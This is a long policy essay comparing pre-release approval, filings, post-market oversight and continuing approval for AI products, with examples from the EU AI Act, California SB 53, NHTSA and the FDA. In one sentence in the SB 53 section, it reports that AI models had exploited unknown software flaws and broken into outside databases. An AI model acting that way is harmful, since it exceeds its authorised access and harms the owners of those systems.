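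The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an FDA for AI, and that the White House then cancelled a signing ceremony in late May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the draft. That draft already ruled out mandatory licensing but allowed 90 days of access, which the final order cut to 30.

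Outsiders still can't tell how the arrangement works. On 3 August, an official confirmed that the administration had finalised the framework but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had not released it by 10 September. It was still unreleased on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as a "de facto" licensing system. Between those two dates, the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

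Critics disagree about whether the June order is too weak or too strong. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who said that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who doubts that it is really voluntary and fears that officials will use it to gain control over other aspects of AI. Sanders is probably right if a company can decline to take part without losing anything, but if it has reason to fear for its government contracts, the arrangement may work much like a licence, without the published criteria and right of appeal that a licensing law could provide.

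Another criticism is that the NSA's director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. Mingyan Liu, who raises this objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and experience with the agencies, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order contains none.

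These changes would make errors less likely, but the results would remain classified. Singer and colleagues value reporting because it gives lawmakers and the public evidence for later rules. Secret tests under an unpublished framework can inform the agencies that run them but are of little use to anyone else.

### Conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems are stricter on paper because the product has to meet legal requirements before sale. These include requirements for risk management, training data quality, accuracy and human oversight. How a maker shows compliance depends on the product.

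For most uses the AI Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the maker carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. A company that makes software for ranking job applicants can therefore put it on the market before anyone outside the company has examined it.

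Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the exception among the listed uses. Their makers can choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, or common specifications that the Commission has adopted in their place. Otherwise they need an outside assessment, usually by a notified body. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority does the assessment instead.

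AI in products that already have their own safety laws is treated differently. It counts as high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product law requires an outside assessment. The notified body that does this assessment then also checks the AI Act's requirements. Software that flags urgent chest X-rays would normally fall into this group, because EU medical device law requires a notified body for most software that informs a diagnosis. Makers of hiring software, by contrast, assess their own products.

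Before release, the maker of a system for one of the listed uses generally has to register it in an EU database. Entries for law enforcement and migration go into a section closed to the public, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers. A maker must also register if it decides that its system isn't high-risk even though it belongs to a listed area, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission proposed in 2025 to abolish this duty, but Parliament and the Council kept it in a simpler form. The authority can see from these entries which companies have exempted themselves. Without them, an official would have to discover the product before questioning the exemption.

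None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved their starting dates.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

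Cooley attributes the delay mainly to harmonised standards that weren't ready. Companies would have had to show that their products complied before anyone had settled how to show it. This supports the view that detailed requirements can come too early, even in a system that relies largely on self-assessment. An authority with a veto would have faced the same problem while also having to approve or refuse products in the meantime. California avoided this problem by letting each company choose its own thresholds and tests, but that makes companies' results hard to compare.

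The delay has a lasting effect on older products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems for the listed uses that are already on the market before 2 December 2027 must meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company could release a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years without a conformity assessment, as long as it didn't substantially change the design. This gives the company a reason to release early and then avoid major changes, even those that would make the tool safer.

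Orrick reports that the Omnibus will also make the AI Office responsible for the conformity assessments of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions. Where such a system needs an outside assessment, a public authority would then decide whether it could go on sale.

### What a filing can do without a veto

A company can file a report showing that its model is dangerous and release the model anyway. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that California has "no systematic way to verify compliance". The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The text of SB 53 largely supports this. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports of serious incidents, but the law doesn't require it to check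 companies' risk assessments, and it provides for no auditor. Singer and colleagues say the approach empowers public bodies to verify companies' claims, but California gives those bodies few means of doing so.

Supporters can reply that a filing changes what happens after release. Suppose a company's framework says it will withhold any model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons until it has added safeguards. Its tests reveal such help, and it releases the model without the safeguards. SB 53 gives no official the power to stop the release. But if the company reports the results honestly, it publishes evidence that it broke its own framework, and the attorney general can sue. If it misleads the public about the risk, it commits a separate violation. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details but must keep the unredacted material for five years, so the evidence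 should still exist when an investigator asks for it. An employee who works on these risks can tell the attorney general, and the law forbids the company from retaliating.

The filing gives the attorney general a dated public statement to compare with the company's internal records. Without it, the attorney general would have to work out what the company knew and when. The statement may not be reliable, but even a false one is useful to a prosecutor who can show that the company knew it was false.

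The liability is small, however. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, and the smallest company that counts as a large developer earns about $1.4 million a day. New York and Illinois can demand up to $3 million for repeat violations. SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model faces no civil penalty under that clause for failing to publish a transparency report. For the biggest companies, bad publicity or a lawsuit under another law may well matter more than the penalty.

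Making companies liable for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to commit to less. A company that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" faces much less risk of liability than one that promises to withhold dangerous models. Companies can also change their frameworks, and SB 53 gives them 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. A company could therefore loosen a commitment, release a model and disclose the change afterwards. Minimum standards for the content of frameworks would deal with both problems, but lawmakers would then have to decide what a good framework contains, which is the kind of judgement a reporting law was supposed to postpone.

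Filings can also help bring about stronger rules. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual summary of serious incidents, and the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom proposed going further on 18 November 2026, with baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight, a cap on AI's ability to improve itself and an emergency power to shut AI systems down. This fits the sequence Singer and colleagues had in mind, with disclosure first and firmer rules later. It is weaker evidence that filings led to the proposal, because California's first annual summary isn't due until January 2027. AI models had already exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases, and those incidents could have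 persuaded the governor without any filings.

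## The case for relying mainly on oversight after release

Some writers would require even less of a maker before release than California does. They would let companies decide when an AI-enabled product is ready, and leave authorities and courts to deal with products that cause harm. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute defends this approach, which he calls "permissionless innovation", in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023). The law would presume a new product acceptable until it was proven harmful, the reverse of the licence that Malgieri and Pasquale want.

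Thierer still wants laws to govern the market. US consumer protection agencies can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, injured people can sue, and companies fear bad publicity. Thierer also points to the recall powers of the FDA, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. But the FDA also reviews many devices before sale, so it is not a good example of permissionless innovation. None of the three agencies has a clear power to recall a chatbot.

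### What use reveals and what delay costs

Testers can check only the situations they think of, and customers soon run into others. Waymo, the largest operator of paid robotaxis in the United States, recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway trips after some drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow down or stop for school buses. These problems came to light on public roads, even though construction zones and school buses are common.

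Delaying a product's release can also harm people. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist quoted in the magazine Reason, argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that existing hazards go on causing harm while people are prevented from trying something better. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new medical program would prevent ten deaths a month if it worked, but had a one-in-20 chance of a fault that would kill 40 people before anyone noticed and withdrew it. On average, a six-month review that always caught the fault would prevent two deaths (1/20 × 40), but the delay would allow 57 deaths that the program would have prevented (19/20 × 60).

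The result depends heavily on how soon someone notices the fault. If it went unnoticed for years and killed 4,000 people, the same review would save 200 lives on average and be well worth the wait.

Thierer's third argument is that every maker pays for a review before release, including the makers of harmless products, while a recall costs only the maker of a faulty one. He cites a study for the European Commission which estimated that the quality management system required by the AI Act would cost a company roughly $193,000 to $330,000 to set up and $71,400 a year to maintain. He also fears that compulsory AI audits would become as slow as US environmental assessments, which now take 4.5 years on average. The FDA cleared VUNO's X-ray software in 178 days, so 4.5 years is close to a worst case.

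Officials can also use the power to approve products for political ends. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies that the government disliked. Officials could misuse investigations and recalls in the same way, but a company could usually keep selling its product while it challenged them.

### The Paragon proposal for medical AI

In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a Paragon Health Institute paper, Coleman and Pencina (2025) apply part of this reasoning to medical devices. They consider the FDA's review before sale necessary but not sufficient. Some AI devices keep learning after a hospital installs them, and others can give different answers to the same input, so a good result in the review may not last. Performance also depends on the hospital's patients and staff, which a central agency can't easily observe.

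Their scheme is voluntary. It leaves most devices to hospitals' existing safety reports and adds checks only where unpredictable output could seriously harm patients.

- **Periodic revalidation** is for devices that keep learning. The maker and the hospital repeat the tests from the FDA submission one, three, six and 12 months after installation, and then once a year.
- **Performance monitoring** is for devices whose design makes their output variable, such as those built on large language models. The hospital continuously tracks errors in real use, including missed diagnoses, false alarms and invented facts.

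A shared registry would then pool summary figures from hospitals that use the same device. If only one hospital had poor results, the cause might be its patients or procedures, but if many did, the maker would probably have to fix the device.

Revalidation costs little because the maker already has the test cases and the correct answers. But because it reuses old cases, it can miss a change in the hospital. If a hospital bought a new scanner and its X-ray software began to miss collapsed lungs, the software might still pass on the old scans. To catch the problem, the hospital would have to add recent scans of its own, as Coleman and Pencina allow, and someone would have to label them.

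The FDA would also hear about some problems late or not at all. Hospitals and makers would review worrying trends first and pass on only those that seemed to come from the device, so that the agency didn't get too many alerts. This would give the maker a say in whether its regulator learns of a problem. Coleman and Pencina also suggest that the FDA could offer a different route through review to makers that commit to surveillance. If that route were easier, the scheme would start to replace review before sale instead of adding to it.

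### Shavell's four factors

The economist Steven Shavell offered a more general way to decide between acting before and after harm. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared lawsuits with safety rules and identified four factors that determine which works better:

1. **Knowledge.** If a company understands its risks better than an authority does, liability has the advantage, because a company that must pay for harm has a reason to use what it knows. A badly informed authority may set a rule that is too strict or too lax.
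2. **Ability to pay.** A company that can't pay for all the harm it might do has too little to lose, which favours rules.
3. **The chance of a lawsuit.** A company that expects to escape suit also takes too little care, which again favours rules.
4. **Administrative cost.** Courts have work to do only when someone sues, while an authority has to apply its rules to everyone. This usually favours liability.

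A hypothetical example illustrates the second and third factors. A company can spend $2 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard prevents $5 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. A company that would certainly have to pay in full will buy it. If the company has only $100 million to lose, the safeguard reduces its expected payments by just $500,000, so the company won't buy it. The company also won't buy it if it can pay in full but victims would successfully sue only one time in five, because the reduction is then $1 million.

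The four factors give different answers for X-ray software and a frontier model.

| Factor | Favours liability when | X-ray software | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The maker knows much more than the authority | Weakly: the FDA has seen many similar products and knows which tests to require | Strongly for ordinary uses, but the developer may not understand the worst risks either |
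| Ability to pay | The maker can pay for all the harm | Mostly: a missed case injures one patient, and the maker can insure | Yes for ordinary harms, no for a catastrophe |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can tell who harmed them and prove it | Doubtful: a patient may never learn that the software failed to flag a scan | Doubtful: the developer, the company that built the product and the user may all share the blame |
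| Administrative cost | There are many products and few do harm | Partly: hundreds of devices need review each year | Weakly: few companies release frontier models, and each model may reach millions of people |

The main weakness of liability for the X-ray software is that patients may not sue. The FDA knows enough to review the software before sale, so there is less reason to wait for harm. An authority that knows little about frontier models has good reason not to write detailed rules for their everyday uses. But a developer that couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent one, and reviewing a few models a year would cost little compared with that damage.

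Shavell was comparing rules with lawsuits, and oversight after release falls somewhere between the two. An authority can investigate without waiting for a victim to sue, and it can order a product off the market even if the maker is bankrupt, but it still has to find out about the harm. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell concluded that using both regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack perfect information and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay.

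### How the United States regulates cars

American vehicle safety law is the main working example of this approach. NHTSA sets performance standards, and each maker certifies that its vehicles meet the ones that apply. No official approves a car before it goes on sale. NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if a car seems to violate a standard, or if it complies but has a dangerous defect. Makers often agree to a recall before the agency orders one, as Tesla did during an investigation of its Autopilot driver-assistance system.

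In the European Union, the maker needs approval before selling a car. It submits a vehicle type to the approval authority of a member state, and a technical service tests representative vehicles. If they pass, the authority grants an approval that is valid throughout the EU. The maker then issues a certificate of conformity with each car, and the authority checks that the factory is still building the approved type. European authorities can order recalls too, so the two systems differ mainly in what happens before the first sale. If it's unclear whether a car meets the rules, a maker has to wait for an answer before selling it in the EU but can rely on its own reading in the United States.

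On 3 September 2026, Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the Cybercab, a robotaxi without a fixed steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and began carrying paying passengers in the cars in Austin, Texas. NHTSA opened an audit of the certification the same day. According to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit covers an estimated 1,000 cars and will examine how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards didn't apply. Tesla has since answered the agency's 21 questions, but Rivers (2026) reported in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version of its reply contains no information.

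Zoox, which also makes a robotaxi without manual controls, applied in September 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight standards. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, explains that NHTSA generally has to find that such an exemption is in the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies. The agency granted the exemption in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. Zoox waited about ten months for a decision that Tesla made for itself. Unless the audit goes badly for Tesla, other companies have little reason to apply for an exemption as Zoox did.

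### Federal rules and bills on automated driving

Most of the federal standards cover the vehicle, not how well its software drives. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for hand or foot brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive, but keeping the same stopping distances. Covington reports that the agency sees a separate question in whether the software brakes at the right moment. Other proposals would exempt these vehicles from rules on windscreen wipers and gear displays. The old standards remain in force until the agency finishes this work, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026).

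To judge how automated vehicles drive, the agency relies mainly on what happens on the road. A standing order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Reports from Avride, which operates in Texas, helped prompt a May 2026 investigation into how its cars change lanes and respond to other vehicles and partly hidden obstacles.

NHTSA now also wants requirements for how automated vehicles drive. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg in an interview republished by Claims Journal that the agency plans to define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, and aims to finish before President Trump's term ends. Manufacturers could then know before release whether a car met the standard. If they continued to certify their own cars, they would have to meet the new rules before release, but the government would still check compliance afterwards.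 In June 2026, a United Nations body approved a global regulation on automated driving with American support, but it has no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA adopts it.

NHTSA has withdrawn AV STEP, a voluntary programme for automated vehicles that the Biden administration had proposed. The agency noted that few companies seemed likely to join and that safety advocates thought a voluntary scheme too limited. The Paragon proposal could have the same problems, since the makers with the most to hide have the least reason to volunteer.

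Congress has not settled the matter. A January 2026 draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would have required companies to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that their driving system is safe, to NHTSA. Smart Cities Dive reported that manufacturers could certify their own safety cases and that the draft would have limited state regulation of vehicles with one on file. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, objected that the draft would allow commercial use without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities". A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket.

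The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act passed the full committee much more easily, by 48 votes to 1. It would give NHTSA a year to decide on each exemption request and require it to study how to get more recalled cars repaired. Consumer Reports said in May that the act was due to become part of a larger transportation bill. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in mid-November campaigners were still urging Democrats to abandon that bill. The version that a House committee approved in May, the BUILD America 250 Act, would also set federal safety requirements for self-driving trucks, including incident reports, and require a human aboard automated school buses.

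### Catastrophes, bankrupt makers and hidden harm

Oversight after release can't undo some harms. If a frontier model helped someone release a dangerous virus, an order to withdraw the model would come too late. The order might not even work, because a developer can shut down a chatbot on its own servers but can't retrieve a model that people have downloaded. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes Thierer's principle as having an exception for technologies that pose a concrete, near-term threat. But often nobody can know whether a model poses such a threat without testing it, so the exception seems to require some testing before release.

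Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* argues in partial reply that a precautionary rule accounts for irreversible harm but gives lawmakers little guidance on what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks. This is a good objection to a general demand that companies prove their models safe, but a weaker one to a test for one specific danger, such as expert help with biological weapons.

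Bankruptcy is an easier problem to deal with, as long as the losses can be insured. The law can require a company to carry insurance, so that victims are paid even if the company fails. An insurer would probably want to examine a risky product before covering it, which would bring back a check before release, done by a private firm. But insurers limit what they will pay. Above that limit, the company again has too little to lose, and the largest AI disasters would exceed any realistic limit.

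Harm that nobody can trace is a problem even when the company responsible could pay for it. Defenders of post-market oversight can answer that reports and pooled data reveal patterns that no single victim could prove. This approach works fairly well for robotaxis, because a crash happens at a known time and place and the operator has to report it. It could work for X-ray software if hospitals compared its flags with patients' final diagnoses. It works much worse for software that ranks job applicants. An employer never sees how the people it rejected would have performed, and a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved, so neither has much to report.

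## The case for approval that continues through use

Oversight after release works only if someone notices a problem and an authority can prove it. A fourth view is that the maker should do more of this work, with its permission to keep selling a product depending on evidence gathered in use. Supporters argue that a single approval decision at launch suits products that stay the same, but AI-enabled products often change after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, some people in the American debate think the FDA's current powers are poorly suited to AI devices and that the agency may need new ones.

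Approval that continues through use takes three main forms. Under staged release, the maker first supplies the product to a limited number of users and may expand only if the results are good enough. Time-limited clearance expires after a set period unless the maker shows that the product still performs well. Under advance authorisation of changes, the maker may update the product without asking again if the authority has already agreed to that kind of update and the new version passes agreed tests.

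### How a product changes after its test

When a maker retrains its model on newer data, the product may become more accurate on average but worse for some groups of people. Many makers also build on another company's general-purpose model. When that company updates the model, the product may give different answers even though the maker hasn't changed its own code.

Customers make changes too. They can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) or adjust settings, such as the score an applicant needs to be shortlisted. They may connect a chatbot to tools that let it search files or send messages, so a model tested only on its answers can now take actions. They can also use an unchanged product for a new purpose, such as ranking employees for promotion with software built to rank job applicants.

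An update to one product can cause problems in another. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery. A second program, from another company, monitors them afterwards and uses the rating to set how readily it raises an alarm. The first company retrains its program, which makes the ratings more accurate for elderly people, but the second company tuned its alarm to the old ratings. Suppose the update moves eight in every 100 patients from high risk to low. The alarm now applies looser limits to those eight and may miss a deterioration it would have caught before, a problem that testing the first program alone wouldn't reveal.

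### Staged release and time-limited clearance

Staged release limits how many people a hidden fault can reach. Suppose a product seriously harms one user in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 people before release would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one case. If the authority then allowed 20,000 users, the product would harm about two of them on average, with an 86% chance of at least one case. Releasing it to two million people at once would harm about 200. The smaller stage helps only if someone traces the harm to the product, so the maker would have to follow up with its first users.

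Continuing approval would also fix a weakness in Malgieri and Pasquale's suggestion that a maker should have to provide proof once its system affects more than a million people. Regulators could require some evidence at 10,000 users, more at 100,000 and a full study at a million.

Developers of general-purpose models already choose to release them in stages. CERRE describes private previews for selected business customers, and trials in which a company gives some users answers from a new version and compares it with the existing one. Executive Order 14409 provides for a period in which trusted partners get a model first. But no authority decides whether the evidence from one stage justifies moving to the next.

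European law doesn't make clear whether such a preview already counts as placing the model on the market. The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, but not "testing in real-world conditions". It has a regulated route for testing high-risk systems on real users, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models.

Time-limited clearance puts the burden of proof back on the maker when it expires. The first term should probably be short, since about 43% of the recalls in a study of 950 AI devices came within a year of authorisation, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

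### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

The third form already exists in American law. Congress authorised predetermined change control plans in 2022. A maker can include a plan in its application for a medical device, and if the FDA accepts it, the maker may later carry out the listed changes without a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance for AI devices that the agency reissued in August 2025, sets out three parts:

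1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and how often the maker expects to make it. It also states whether the software will change automatically or a person will decide, and whether the change will reach every customer or only some sites.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the results that a new version must achieve.
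3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include using new data to improve accuracy, making the device compatible with more types of scanner, and improving performance for a particular group of patients whom the device already covers. The device must keep its intended use. It must generally also keep its indications for use, which state the condition and patients it is for, because the FDA thinks it would struggle to judge most changes to these in advance.

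Before each update, the maker checks whether the plan lists the change and whether it has followed the protocol and met the criteria. If so, it records the change, updates the labelling and releases the new version. If not, it will probably need a new submission. In one of the FDA's examples, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard (the source of the correct answers) from the one in its protocol. It needs a new submission even though the plan lists the change. If a company departs from its plan and sells the device anyway, the FDA can seek to have the device seized or ask a court to stop the sales.

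These plans are only a limited form of continuing approval. The maker decides whether a new version has passed, and the FDA doesn't intend to re-review such changes when the maker next applies for something else. In effect, the agency makes one decision at launch that covers several future versions. Evidence from use plays some part. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the protocol should provide for monitoring in real use and set conditions for returning to an earlier version.

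The law also limits the effect of an unreviewed change on the review of other devices. A competitor that uses the device as a predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA authorised, not one the maker has since changed under its plan. A changed version can become a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later submission.

### Retraining X-ray software and extending it to children

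Suppose the FDA has cleared a company's software for flagging collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays. The software finds 95% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags 4% of other scans, which is close to VUNO's results. The company's plan lets it retrain the model on new scans, including scans from additional X-ray machines, if the new version does at least as well on both measures. The test set must contain 250 new scans that show a collapsed lung and 500 that don't.

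A year later, the company retrains the model. The new version finds 243 of the 250 collapsed lungs (97.2%) and wrongly flags 18 of the other 500 scans (3.6%). If the company has followed the rest of the protocol, it can send the update to hospitals without asking the FDA. If the new version had wrongly flagged 30 scans (6%), the company couldn't have released it under the plan, even though it found more collapsed lungs than the old one. A real plan would also have to specify how to allow for chance in the results.

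Now suppose the company also trains the software on children's scans and finds that it does equally well on them. The company still needs a new submission before it can offer the software for children, because the FDA cleared the original for adults only and has never considered how to test it on children. The agency would probably want to know, for example, whether the test included enough infants and who supplied the correct answers.

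If the original clearance had included children, the company could have listed better performance in children as a planned change. If it hadn't listed that change, it would need a new submission to advertise the improvement. The FDA takes this position in an example about ultrasound software already authorised for both adults and children. It is just as strict about new findings. In another example, a company's software flags misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays. If the company trains it to detect collapsed lungs with the same accuracy, that change also needs a new submission.

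### Few AI devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found that 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. They call this a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices and conclude that makers face barriers nobody has yet identified.

The researchers also checked whether the plans reported a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 72% of the plans included all four. About 12 plans lacked at least one element in what the researchers could see, although the FDA may have received more than the public did.

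The low uptake may partly reflect how new the plans are. The FDA authorised the first of the 43 in the third quarter of 2023 and didn't publish its final guidance until December 2024. Healthcare Dive reported that month that the AI devices on the market were still "locked", meaning their algorithms couldn't adapt over time. A maker that expects to update its product every two years may also find it easier to submit each update when it is ready than to design and defend the tests in advance. The figures don't show which explanation is right, or whether devices with plans perform better than those without.

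### Substantial modification in the EU

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when someone makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. This is a change after release that the maker didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. Under *Article 43*, the duty applies even if the current user simply keeps using the modified system. The maker shouldn't have to start from nothing, because the Blue Guide doesn't require repeating tests of unaffected aspects.

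Like the FDA, the EU allows for changes planned in advance. When a system keeps learning in use, the resulting changes don't count as a substantial modification if the maker defined and assessed them at the start and described them in the technical documentation. Changes beyond those limits can still trigger a new assessment.

CERRE works through the test with software that a retailer uses to rank applicants for entry-level jobs.

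| Change to the hiring software | Is a new assessment needed? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses it to judge employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds video analysis | Probably, unless the initial assessment anticipated this |
| The retailer uses it for every job it advertises | Unclear |
| The retailer retrains it regularly on the past year's applications | Unclear, unless the initial assessment covered the retraining and its effects |
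| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the settings | Unclear; the risk may change although the code doesn't |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated it |

A customer that makes a substantial modification legally becomes the provider. If the retailer extended the software to promotions, it would have to carry out the new assessment itself, probably knowing much less about the model than the vendor does.

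The main difference from the American system is who agrees to the plan. The FDA reviews a medical device's plan before authorising the device. For hiring software, the maker does its own conformity assessment, so it decides which future changes to include. CERRE calls this a strategic choice. A maker that defines the assessment broadly may never need another one.

General-purpose chatbots don't fit this scheme well, because they usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change against. A company that builds a tool for ranking applicants on top of a chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If its personnel staff only use the office chatbot to summarise and compare CVs, CERRE considers it unclear whether the company becomes a provider. A strict reading would turn many ordinary employers into providers, while a lenient one would let them avoid the rules by doing much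 the same work with a general tool.

### Expiry dates, unfinished studies and the reviewers' workload

Temporary permission may become permanent in practice. Once hospitals have reorganised their work around a product, letting its permission expire would disrupt patient care, and the maker can cite that disruption when it asks for an extension. Lawmakers also struggle to keep to deadlines, as the EU showed when it postponed its high-risk rules.

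When an approval expires, an authority could bar new customers but let existing ones keep the product for a few months under closer monitoring. The maker would lose sales, but hospitals already using the software would not have to stop immediately. This would be easier during a staged release, when fewer people depend on the product.

A company also has less reason to finish a follow-up study once it can sell the product. An expiry date on the approval gives the authority the same leverage it had before launch, because a company that doesn't finish the study can no longer sell the product.

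A deadline can't help if the maker can't get the evidence. To find out how many collapsed lungs its software missed, a company needs the patients' final diagnoses, which the hospitals hold. Coleman and Pencina's registry could supply summary figures, but hospitals would join it voluntarily, so renewal might depend on data that nobody has to provide. The FDA may also lack some of the powers it would need. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has told the agency to assess what legal changes, if any, it needs to oversee how AI devices perform after deployment.

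Continuing approval could also overwhelm the reviewers. The FDA has authorised roughly 1,450 AI devices, including about 265 a year from 2023 to 2025. If all 1,450 are still on sale, annual renewal would add that many decisions a year, more than five times the agency's present number. Renewal every five years would add 290 a year, which would still roughly double the work if each took as long as a first review. If the agency reviewed every update and each device had four a year, it would have 5,800 updates to review annually.

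Authorising changes in advance best answers this objection, because reviewers can then concentrate on changes that fall outside the plans. The authority could also inspect a sample of the updates and order a full review when a product's results get worse. CERRE recommends that the EU publish examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial, as it already does for medical devices, so that makers and authorities would have fewer case-by-case arguments. With all these shortcuts, the authority has to trust the maker's judgment on most updates.

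Such plans would help less with frontier models. A plan works when the maker can list a few changes and a test for each, but a new version of a general-purpose model may behave differently in thousands of tasks. Staged release suits these models better because the authority doesn't have to predict what will change. However, the developer must keep control of the model. Once people can download it, nobody can confine it to a first group of users or stop its use when its permission expires.

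## What a test before launch can show about minimum safety

Authorities rely on tests of a limited number of cases when they approve a product, read a filing about it or accept a plan for changing it. A few hundred cases can be enough to measure how often a product makes a common mistake, but ruling out a rare one may take millions.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a product fails in a fraction p of the cases it handles, and a tester tries n of them. The chance of getting through one case without a failure is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the tester rules out any failure rate that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains possible satisfies

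(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. When the number of cases, n, is more than about 30, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Drug regulators use the same approximation for side effects that did not occur in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

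| Cases without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible | Failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |

The true failure rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the test can't establish that. A product that fails once in 10,000 cases would pass 3,000 cases without a failure about 74% of the time. A single failure in the 3,000 cases would raise the bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

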